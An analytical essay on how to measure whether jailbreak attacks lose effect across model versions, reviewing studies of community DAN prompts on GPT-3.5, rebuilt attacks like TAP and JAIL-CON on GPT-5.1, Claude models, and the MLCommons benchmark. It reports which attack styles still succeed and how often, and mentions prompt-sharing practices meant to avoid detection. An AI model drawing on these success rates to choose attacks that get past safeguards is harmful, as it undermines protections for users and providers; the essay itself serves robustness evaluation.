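Replaying a fixed prompt tests whether people can still copy an old jailbreak, while an adaptive attack tests whether people willing to search can still find a new one. A study that runs both tests on an old and a new model can get four patterns of results.

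| Fixed prompts on the new model | Adaptive attack on the new model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Work much less often | Works about as often | The model or a filter recognises the known prompts |
| Work much less often | Works much less often | The model resists more widely, or the adaptive attack is out of date |
| Work about as often | Works about as often | Little has changed |
| Work about as often | Works much less often | The provider has learned to detect automated searching |

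An adaptive attack can go out of date because it usually relies on a second model, the attacker model, to write the prompts. An attacker model from 2023 may be too weak to break a 2026 model that a newer attacker model could break. But if researchers upgrade the attacker model, they change the attack as well as the target.

### Community prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

The best evidence of a model recognising known prompts dates from 2023. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites. They grouped prompts with similar wording and took five from each of the 11 largest groups, including the earliest and the latest. They combined each of these 55 prompts with each of 390 questions and sent every combination five times. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller groups.

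The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5. The second column is the unattacked baseline.

| Snapshot | No jailbreak | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Small groups, average | Small groups, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100.0% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100.0% |
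| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Almost nothing changed between March and June. In November, the average for the large groups fell by 57 percentage points, and 39 of the 55 prompts scored below 10%. The baseline didn't change. It was high because many questions were about subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, such as tailored legal advice and political campaigning, but the model usually answered them anyway. If OpenAI had made the model more cautious about these subjects in general, the baseline should have fallen too.

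By November, adding a jailbreak prompt made the model about four times less likely to answer. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has also found systems that did better under attack than without it.

Even the remaining 10.3% may be too high. The judge was ChatGLM, a small open-weight model whose labels matched human labels on 89.8% of 400 responses. Its precision and recall imply that it marked about 14% of the failed attacks in that sample as successes, although plain refusals are probably easier to judge than most failures.

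Shen and colleagues then combined the failed prompts with harmless questions, such as what 1 plus 1 equals. The November snapshot still refused to answer. Because the questions were harmless, the model must have been reacting to the jailbreak text. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard against jailbreaks without announcing it.

The check doesn't show what kind of safeguard blocked the prompts. It could have been a filter in front of the model, or OpenAI could have trained the model on those prompts. OpenAI could also have trained the model to refuse any message that tells it to ignore its rules, which would stop new prompts of that type as well as known ones. The paper doesn't report how many prompts the researchers checked this way, or whether the June snapshot answered the same harmless questions. It probably did, since it answered most of the harmful ones.

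Prompts written after the November snapshot could help distinguish between these explanations, because OpenAI can't have trained that snapshot on them. Five of the 11 large groups include prompts dated after 6 November, so a few of the 55 prompts were probably new to the model. The paper doesn't report their results separately.

Rewording the prompts gives a partial answer. Shen and colleagues used automatic paraphrasing and random typos, which raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to between 52% and 86%. If the safeguard blocked only the exact wording, nearly all the reworded prompts should have got past it, but the best method recovered only about half of the average loss. Either the safeguard blocked a broader style of prompt or the rewording made the prompts less effective. Testing the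 reworded prompts on the June snapshot could have distinguished these explanations.

Some of the gain may also be luck. It took about seven to ten rewordings on average to beat a prompt's original success rate, and if the researchers reported the rewordings that succeeded, they would have favored ones that scored well by chance (the winner's curse).

Results from other attacks on the same snapshots also suggest that the later model recognizes known prompts. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the refusal rate rose by 42 percentage points from the June to the November snapshot under GPTFuzz, which starts from human-written jailbreak templates. It rose by only 11 points under PAIR and 10 under TAP, which write their own prompts. The two studies used different requests and judges, but attacks that relied more on known text lost more of their effect. Chu and colleagues saw a similar split between hand-written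 and automated attacks in February 2024.

The average success rate also fell more for popular prompts than for obscure ones, by 57 points in the large groups and 45 in the small ones. Three prompts from the small groups still worked more than 80% of the time in November, and two of them came from Discord. Some Discord users had asked others not to repost their prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. A retrospective study that draws on popular websites would miss prompts like these.

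### Thirty attacks on ten models

The GPT-3.5 results cover one product line in its first year, when most jailbreaks were texts that people copied and pasted. More recently, *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 attacks from their papers and ran all of them on ten models, with the same set of requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

On average, the attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. The lowest reported average was 9.13%, for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Half of the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, though all of them worked at least 50% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

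Individual attacks vary widely around these averages, with success rates on GPT-5.1 ranging from 0% to 94%. On GPT-OSS-120B, one attack that makes the model decode a request in several steps succeeded 82% of the time, and one that disguises the request as work on a crime report succeeded 51.1% of the time. Those two account for nearly half of the model's average, and the other 28 attacks average about 5%.

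If providers mainly block attacks they already know, older attacks should do worse than newer ones on GPT-5.1. The paper's text gives GPT-5.1 rates for six attacks.

| Attack | Paper dated | Rebuilt attack on original target | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAIL-CON, first version (two tasks at once) | October 2025 | 90.6% on GPT-4o | 94% |
| JAIL-CON, second version | October 2025 | 78.1% on GPT-4o | 90% |
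| AIR (indirect request over several turns) | October 2024 | 100% on GPT-4o | 78% |
| AIM (encoding) | June 2025 | 88% on GPT-4 | 0% |
| TAP (adaptive search) | December 2023 | 86% on GPT-4o | 0% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | November 2023 | 42% on GPT-4 | 0% |

This AIM is unrelated to the role-play prompt of the same name. Both attacks from 2023 failed completely, and both versions of the newest attack worked nearly every time. But the encoding attack, which was only a few months older than JAIL-CON, also failed. The paper mentions these six because they are extreme cases, so they can't establish a trend across all 30.

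Even a clear trend by attack age would be hard to interpret, because newer attacks were developed on models closer to GPT-5.1. The three attacks that still work originally targeted GPT-4o, while two of the three that failed targeted the older GPT-4. A newer attack may therefore do better because it suits recent models rather than because OpenAI has had less time to block it.

TAP writes new prompts for each request, so blocking old TAP prompts would do little to stop it. Yet it never worked on GPT-5.1, which suggests that providers do more than block known prompts.

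TAP was not the only adaptive attack to do worse. Six of the 30 attacks, including TAP, adjust to the target's responses, and their average success rate fell from 71.5% on GPT-4 to 26.8% on GPT-5.1. This is good evidence that GPT-5.1 resists more than a set of known prompts. The five besides TAP still averaged about 32% on GPT-5.1, so searching for a working prompt can still succeed.

The fall may have other causes. The researchers kept each attack's original settings, so TAP may have failed because those settings are too weak for a newer model. The true success rate may also be above 0%, since 50 failures in a row would be compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. The requests came from AdvBench, which has been public since 2023. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 on those requests, the model may refuse them under many disguises and still be easier to break with a new request.

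The paper also compares adaptive attacks with those that try many random variations of a prompt without learning from the responses. The random attacks did better on GPT-5.1, averaging 50.9%, but only because of the two versions of JAIL-CON. The other three averaged about 24%, slightly below the adaptive attacks, so the higher average is weak evidence that feedback no longer helps an attacker.

### Recent Claude models

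*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested fixed templates and freshly written attacks on some of the same models. It used 7,826 harmful requests to attack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A response counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified it as harmful.

The fixed templates included encodings, requests split into parts, and role-play in the style of the 2023 community prompts. In the persuasion attack, a second model rewrote each request once, using a persuasive argument, and got no feedback.

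| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not tested |
| TAP | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| TAP and persuasion combined | 902 of 15,652 (5.76%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.72%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.19%) |

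The fixed templates almost never worked. Their success rates count each template as a separate attempt, while a whole TAP search counts as one, which exaggerates TAP's advantage. But even if all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 involved different requests, the templates together would have succeeded on 1.0% of requests, compared with 8.5% for TAP. Long searches don't explain most of TAP's advantage, since slightly more than half of its recorded successes on the two Fable models came at the first step.

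The persuasion results suggest that new wording can help an attack succeed even without feedback. On Fable 5.1, a single rewrite worked almost as often as a full TAP search. A study that replayed only old templates on these models would have missed nearly all the successes.

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and the least robust on the two attacks that all three faced. But its ranking against Opus 4.8 depends on the judging rule: Opus 4.8 does slightly worse if the rule requires only one or two harmful verdicts, and Fable 5.1 does if it requires three or more. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule, which agrees with 0DIN's finding that far fewer of its catalogued jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8.

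Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from how often it gave no response. It answered 56.1% of attempts, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1 and 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5, 12.1% on Fable 5.1 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that the models are about equally easy to break with TAP once they respond. But an empty response also stops an attacker, so excluding those attempts understates the protection. For persuasion attacks, the gap remained large among answered attempts, with success rates of 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

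The comparison between the two Fable models has a more serious problem, because the model that wrote the attacks also changed. Qwen3-32B wrote them for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote them for Fable 5.1, both with their refusals removed. Franco argues that a stronger writer should have helped both attacks about equally, while persuasion gained far more than TAP. This isn't convincing, because a persuasion prompt gets only one try and so depends heavily on how well the model writes it, while TAP can recover from a poor start. He also writes that the TAP gap disappears among answered attempts, but his own figures still differ, at 9.7% and 12.1%. He acknowledges that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer writer would settle the question and that nobody has done it.

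Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which developed HackAgent, the open-source testing tool he used. The paper states that the study is independent of Anthropic. The lab has some interest in showing that its tool finds weaknesses and that every new release needs testing, which could lead it to interpret the totals in an alarming way. It has no obvious reason to favor one Claude model over another.

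### How far the resistance extends

Together, the three studies suggest that later models have improved but still have the weakness. Providers learn to stop known prompts, as the refusal of harmless arithmetic shows most directly, and fixed templates now almost never work on at least some leading models. Some later models also resist attacks that write new prompts, since the adaptive attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* did much worse on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-4. But other attacks still work on GPT-5.1 most of the time, and newly written prompts still break each of the Claude models.

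For a given pair of models, the version gap, B − C, varies with the attack. Between the June and November snapshots of GPT-3.5, it was 57 points for popular community prompts and about 10 for TAP.

None of the three studies ran the same fixed prompts and the same adaptive attack on successive versions of one model. Franco's tests of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come closest. Franco used the same attacker model on both, and the templates, TAP and persuasion all did worse on Fable 5, which suggests wider resistance. However, the two models belong to different product lines, and much of the TAP difference came from empty responses. For GPT-5.1, the most useful next test would be TAP with a stronger attacker model, on requests that OpenAI is unlikely to have seen.

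## How studies control for selection and version change

Researchers can't undo the selection that shaped the published record of jailbreaks, but they can avoid introducing more. They can also separate the effect of a new model from the effects of scoring and chance. The table lists steps that help.

| Step | Error it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rule for including attacks before testing, and report every exclusion | Dropping attacks because of their results | Attacks that nobody published |
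| Keep copies of open-weight models as reference points | Unnoticed changes to the model | Hosted models, which may change in other ways |
| Use the same requests, judge and number of attempts for every version | Differences in scoring | Judge errors that vary between models |
| Send the same requests without an attack | Counting answers that needed no jailbreak | Refusals caused by the jailbreak text itself |
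| Analyse each attack's original target separately | The advantage an attack has on the model it was tuned to | A smaller advantage on similar models |
| Run the test twice on one version | Mistaking chance for change | Changes too small for the test to detect |
| Run fixed prompts and adaptive attacks on both versions | Mistaking the blocking of known prompts for wider resistance | Reliance on an assumption about how the two would have changed |

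### Choosing attacks before seeing results

Researchers might use a written rule to include every single-turn attack from papers published between 2023 and 2025 that report a success rate on a chat model. If too many attacks qualify, they can draw a random sample. Without a written rule, they could drop an attack with poor results as outdated when they might have kept it if it had done well.

Some eligible attacks won't run, perhaps because the code is missing or the attack needs access to a model's internals. Suppose 60 of 100 eligible attacks run, with an average success rate of 50%. They contribute 0.6 × 50, or 30 points, to the average over all 100. If the other 40 attacks would never have worked, the overall average is 30%. If they would always have worked, it is 70%. In general, if a share r of the attacks run and their average rate is m, then

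r × m ≤ average over all eligible attacks ≤ r × m + (1 − r)

These bounds hold whatever the reason for the missing results, though they ignore sampling error. Researchers can narrow them by assuming more about the missing results. For example, if the 40 missing attacks would have averaged between 20% and 80%, the overall average lies between 38% and 62%.

The bounds on a change between two versions are wider, because a missing attack could have gone from always working to never working, or the reverse. If researchers ran 60 of the 100 attacks and those lost an average of 30 points, the average over all 100 could have fallen by as much as 58 points or risen by as much as 22. With the same 30-point loss, they would need to run at least 77 of the 100 attacks to be sure that the overall average fell.

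The rule should also say how to choose each attack's configuration. If researchers pick the best configuration on one set of requests and measure its success on another, luck in the first test can't inflate the rate they report. Kaplan did something similar when he measured how harmful training data changes a model's behaviour. In a small early run, a model's share of acceptable answers to questions about its own interests fell by about 18 percentage points. Because this was one of the clearest effects, he tested it again with new questions and found a fall of 12 points. The early estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with the later one, but Kaplan notes that some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick an effect for its size.

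### Keeping the test the same

Researchers who test a hosted model in January and again in June should also test an open-weight model on both dates, because its weights will not have changed. If the attack's success rate on the open-weight model falls by 8 points, the cause must be chance, the judge, the attack code or the hardware, and the same cause may have affected the hosted model's results.

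Running the open-weight model on one's own computers is safest because results can vary with where a model is hosted. Chao and colleagues found that success rates on Vicuna differed by up to 1 to 3 percentage points between a hosting company's service and a local copy. Kaplan's measurements of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

The settings also have to stay the same, including whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan trained an open-weight Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The two gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions about equally often with reasoning on, but with reasoning off, the model trained mostly on harmful advice did so 30 points less often. This shows that a change in one setting can look like a change in the model, though these were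 not jailbreak tests.

Kaplan argues that using the same judge to rate a model before and after a change cancels out the judge's biases, as long as those biases stay the same. But a judge's biases can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a harmless kind of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack.

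If researchers know those error rates, they can correct the success rate for single attempts:

true rate = (measured rate − share of failures accepted) / (share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted)

Suppose a judge labels 90% of successful attacks as successes on both model versions, but also labels 10% of failed attacks as successes on the old version and 30% on the new one. The measured success rates are 50% and 42%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives 50% and 20%, so the success rate actually fell by 30 points rather than 8.

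The baseline without the attack needs the same number of attempts as the attack. If an attack gets 50 tries at each request, Chouldechova and colleagues would compare it with sending the plain request 50 times. They also point out that researchers often can't fix a mismatched comparison later without detailed records, which is a good reason to save every response.

Testing harmless requests is also useful. If a new version refuses more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, it may simply have become more cautious. Chao and colleagues paired each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, and Vicuna refused 9%.

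Including an attack's original target, the model it was developed on, can inflate average success rates because the attack was published after it worked on that model. Suppose a study tests a set of attacks on two old models and one new one. Half of the attacks were developed on the first old model and half on the second. Each attack succeeds 80% of the time on its original target and 50% of the time on the other two models. The average success rate is 65% on the old models and 50% on the new one, so the new model looks 15 percentage points safer. When each attack's original target is excluded, the average is 50% on both the old models and the new one. The results on original targets are still worth reporting because they are the only check on the published rates.

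### Measuring chance

A null test, in which researchers run an attack twice on the same version, also helps them work out the smallest change they could detect. Kaplan defines this as a change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

For two tests of 100 requests, with one attempt at each and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.071

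or 7.1 percentage points. The smallest detectable change is therefore about 20 points. Halving it to 10 would take 400 requests. If both tests use the same requests, comparing the results request by request usually gives a more precise answer.

Repeating the same requests improves an estimate of the success rate less than adding new ones, because easy requests tend to succeed each time and hard ones tend to fail. Kaplan handled a similar problem by treating each question and its rewordings as one unit when calculating margins of error.

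When a test finds no change, Kaplan uses a 90% confidence interval to show how large a change the test could have missed. If the interval runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 7, the success rate may have risen by as much as 7 points, and a study that describes the model as unchanged should also report that possibility.

### Comparing two falls

Difference-in-differences estimates how much of a change is specific to one group by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in that group. Here, the fixed prompts are the group of interest and the freshly run adaptive attacks are the comparison.

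| Attack | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 60% | 15% | −45 points |
| Adaptive attacks | 70% | 50% | −20 points |

The fixed prompts lost 25 points more than the adaptive attacks (−45 − (−20) = −25). The extra loss may come from the provider training the new version to refuse the known prompts, while the 20 points that both lost would reflect wider resistance. Subtracting also removes the effect of anything that changes both results equally, such as a judge that is stricter with the new version.

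The method assumes that, if the provider had not reacted to the known prompts, both success rates would have changed by the same number of points. This could easily be wrong. A fixed prompt may fail on the new version because it was written for the old version's behavior, even if the provider has never seen it, and an adaptive attack may fail because the model that writes its prompts is out of date.

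The result can also depend on whether a study measures the drop in success rate in percentage points or as a proportion of the original rate. Suppose the success rate of fixed prompts falls from 20% to 5% and that of adaptive attacks falls from 80% to 60%. The fixed prompts lose fewer points (15 against 20) but a larger share of their original rate (three-quarters against one-quarter). Comparing proportions suggests that the provider targeted known prompts, while comparing points suggests that it did not.

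Researchers can check the assumption on two versions released before the prompts became public. If the two success rates changed by about the same amount between those versions, it is more plausible that they would have kept doing so without publication. A better comparison group, if available, is a set of similar prompts written at the same time but never published. Both sets would be equally suited to the old version, but the provider would have had access only to the published set.

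As in any test for drift, the old version's rates must come from a new run, not from the saved successes.

Both falls also have to come from the same study. The 57-point fall for community prompts on GPT-3.5 and the 10-point fall for TAP come from studies that used different requests and judges, so subtracting one from the other would not cancel scoring errors.

### Age, publication date and test date

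Retrospective studies often test whether older attacks work less well. An attack's age is the test date minus the publication date, so any two of these determine the third. The invented success rates below show why this is a problem.

| Published | Tested in 2025 | Tested in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60% | 50% |
| 2024 | 70% | 60% |
| 2025 | 80% | 70% |

Every number in the table fits two different explanations. One is that attacks lose 10 points for each year of age, perhaps because providers gradually learn to block them. The other is that age has no effect, models get 10 points safer each year, and each year's new attacks are 10 points stronger than the last.

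More data of the same kind won't help. Suppose a model of the success rate includes straight-line effects for all three:

rate = a + b × age + c × publication date + d × test date

An attack's age when tested is its test date minus its publication date. Adding any number k to the slopes for age and publication date, and subtracting k from the slope for test date, therefore leaves every predicted rate the same. A study can separate the three linear trends only by assuming something about at least one of them, for example that newly published attacks have not become stronger.

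Sudden changes are easier to identify. On 16 February 2024, success rates on GPT-3.5 fell abruptly for attacks of different ages, so the ageing of the attacks could not have caused the drop. Researchers can also replace dates with more direct information, such as whether a prompt was public before a model's training ended.

### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) used several of these steps in one large test. The benchmark reruns known attacks and faces the same selection problems as a retrospective study, but it does not compare successive versions of a model.

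One study sorts attacks by how they get past a model's safeguards, an approach that MLCommons (2026) introduced as a remedy for ad hoc testing. The scheme has eight categories, divided into 17 narrower mechanisms, and the researchers chose at least one attack from each category. This prevents a set made up almost entirely of, say, role-play prompts. But the scheme doesn't determine which attack to pick within a category, and the 12 attacks they ran can't cover all 17 mechanisms, because each attack counts towards only one.

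The researchers took 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and sent them to eight open-weight models with and without the attacks. One panel of judge models scored all the responses. The difference between the two rates is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate without attack

The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for violent crime, where the rate went from 1.56% to 16.67%. With 24 requests and eight models, the 1.56% baseline is 3 unsafe responses out of 192, so a few more would have changed it considerably.

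An earlier edition of the benchmark, released in October 2025, reported a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the later edition's smaller gap as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed between editions.

They also compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 859 responses, most of which had a single labeller. The judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of responses however safe the model was, and the measured unsafe rates were only 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than most.

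Researchers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the result. If the judge raised more false alarms on attacked responses than on plain ones, some of the 7.57 points is judge error. Maple and colleagues accept that the unsafe rates are imprecise, but consider the judge stable enough to rank models in broad grades.

### Where selection returned

The researchers chose the attacks by mechanism, but they chose each attack's configurations by success rate. They tried a range of configurations on about 15 requests and three models, and kept those with the highest rates. They did not reuse these requests in the main test, so lucky results on them can't inflate the final rates. But the chosen configurations may suit the three models unusually well, and one of those models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight in the main test.

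The same Qwen model had helped write the prompts for one attack. The researchers noticed this after the tests and kept both the model and the attack. They calculated how much that attack could have raised Qwen's unsafe rate, R, across the 11 attacks in the results. If the attack worked every time, the other ten had an average unsafe rate of (11R − 1) / 10, which is lower than R by (1 − R) / 10. If R were 40%, the attack could have raised it by at most 6 percentage points. But this limit covers only one attack, and using Qwen to choose configurations could have raised its rate for every attack.

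The researchers also screened the prompts by how models responded. They sent about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, to 12 models. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two models and, among those, favoured the ones that most models had answered safely. Two reviewers made the final choice.

Every request therefore had an unsafe rate of at least 2 in 12, or 16.7%, during screening. In the main test, the same requests averaged 11.08% without an attack. The eight tested models may have been safer than the 12 used for screening, or some requests may have passed the screen by chance or through a judge's mistake. Either way, the final rates describe the selected requests rather than harmful requests in general.

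The researchers also filtered the models, picking ten of the most downloaded open-weight ones offered by Together AI, a hosting company. Together AI then changed its catalogue, and the researchers could not finish testing two of the ten. The average rate of unsafe responses under attack for all ten would lie between 14.9% (if those two never gave one) and 34.9% (if they always did).

The two lost models were probably small, since the plan was for five small and five large models and only three of the final eight were small. Those three had an average gap of about 21 points. If the missing two had matched them, the overall gap would have been about 10 points instead of 7.57. The weights of the missing models may have outlasted the hosting service, so a team with its own copies and computers could have finished the test.

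The size comparison is also uncertain because the paper defines small models as those with no more than 31 billion parameters but lists Gemma 4 31B as large. Counting it as small would bring the average gap for small models below 16 points, because Gemma did better under attack than without it.

The judge could not handle one of the 12 attacks, so there was no result for its whole category, attacks that disguise the content of a request. If the other 11 have equal weight, the average over all 12 is between 17.1% and 25.4%, depending on the missing result. When an attack produced broken prompts, the researchers replaced them with prompts from another attack in the same category. This kept the categories filled but favoured attacks that are easy to automate.

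Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates and suggest several reasons. Papers define success differently, older models may have been easier to break, and attacks tuned to one model may not work well on others. These explanations correspond to the scoring gap and the version gap. They do not list luck or selective reporting in the original papers, which they can't rule out without repeating the original tests.

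### Three models that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The five large models also gave slightly fewer on average, so the overall rise in unsafe responses came from the three small models.

Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may have failed to interpret the altered request, or that the judge may have failed to interpret a disguised response. They also suggest that a model may have detected the jailbreak and refused because of it, much as the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 refused harmless arithmetic inside a jailbreak prompt.

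These explanations have different implications for safety. A model that refuses because it recognises a familiar format may still answer the same request in a new one, while a model that can't follow an encoding may become easier to attack as it improves. The benchmark's results don't show which explanation applies, but placing harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks, as in that test of GPT-3.5, would help. A model that answers those with nonsense probably didn't understand the request. In future work, Maple and colleagues may separate refusals triggered by the jailbreak from those triggered by the harmful request.

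### Open and withheld attack sets

Chao and colleagues and MLCommons made opposite decisions about publishing their attacks.

| Material | JailbreakBench | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | Public | Withheld |
| Model responses | Public, with the judge's verdicts | Available to authorised reviewers |
| Judge | Public model and instructions | Scoring rules and error rates public, models and instructions withheld |
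| Test dates | Shown on the public leaderboard | Kept in internal records |

JailbreakBench's archive is well suited to retrospective work because each entry includes the prompt, the response, the attack's settings and the number of queries it made. Researchers can re-score the old responses with a new judge and estimate the scoring gap, even if the model is no longer available. They can also replay the prompts on a saved copy of Vicuna or Llama 2, or on a new model.

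Chao and colleagues argue that publishing the prompts adds little risk, because most attack code is already public and most of the information the prompts elicit is on the web. They also hope developers will train models on the archive to make them more resistant. Within two months of the first release, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using parts of the benchmark.

The same training would make the archive a worse test. A model can improve its score by learning to refuse the archived prompts, even if it doesn't resist new ones. Maple and colleagues withhold their attacks partly for this reason. They cite BenchRisk, a study of how benchmarks fail, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no useful lifespan. They are also concerned about misuse, which is why MLCommons said it withheld the attack prompts in the first edition. Developers can't patch every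 copy of an open-weight model after a prompt becomes public.

Chao and colleagues accept new attacks into their archive, including adaptive ones, and plan to re-evaluate success rates on closed models periodically. These updates help if new attacks arrive faster than developers can train on them, but they also make scores from different years harder to compare unless researchers rerun the same attacks on the older models.

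Secrecy prevents outsiders from replicating the results or checking whether an attack was set up properly. Maple and colleagues reply that they keep full records and will show them to auditors and trusted researchers under controlled conditions. So far, the only review of the attack code that they mention was by an MLCommons member organisation, which is a weaker check than letting any sceptical researcher rerun the test.

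The secrecy is also incomplete. The attacks come from known work and the underlying requests from a public set, so developers could have trained on both, though not on the exact combinations. Maple and colleagues left out closed models, partly because sending them the prompts would have meant losing control of the data. Providers can change these models without notice, so the benchmark does not yet measure version drift where it is hardest to detect.

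Benchmark maintainers could keep their current attacks private and publish each set when a new one replaces it. Researchers could then rerun the old tests on saved open-weight models. If the maintainers also held back a random half of each set, the success rates of the published and unpublished halves could be compared on later models to estimate how much of the decline came from publication. The published half might still work on open-weight models already in use, so this would not satisfy anyone mainly concerned about misuse.
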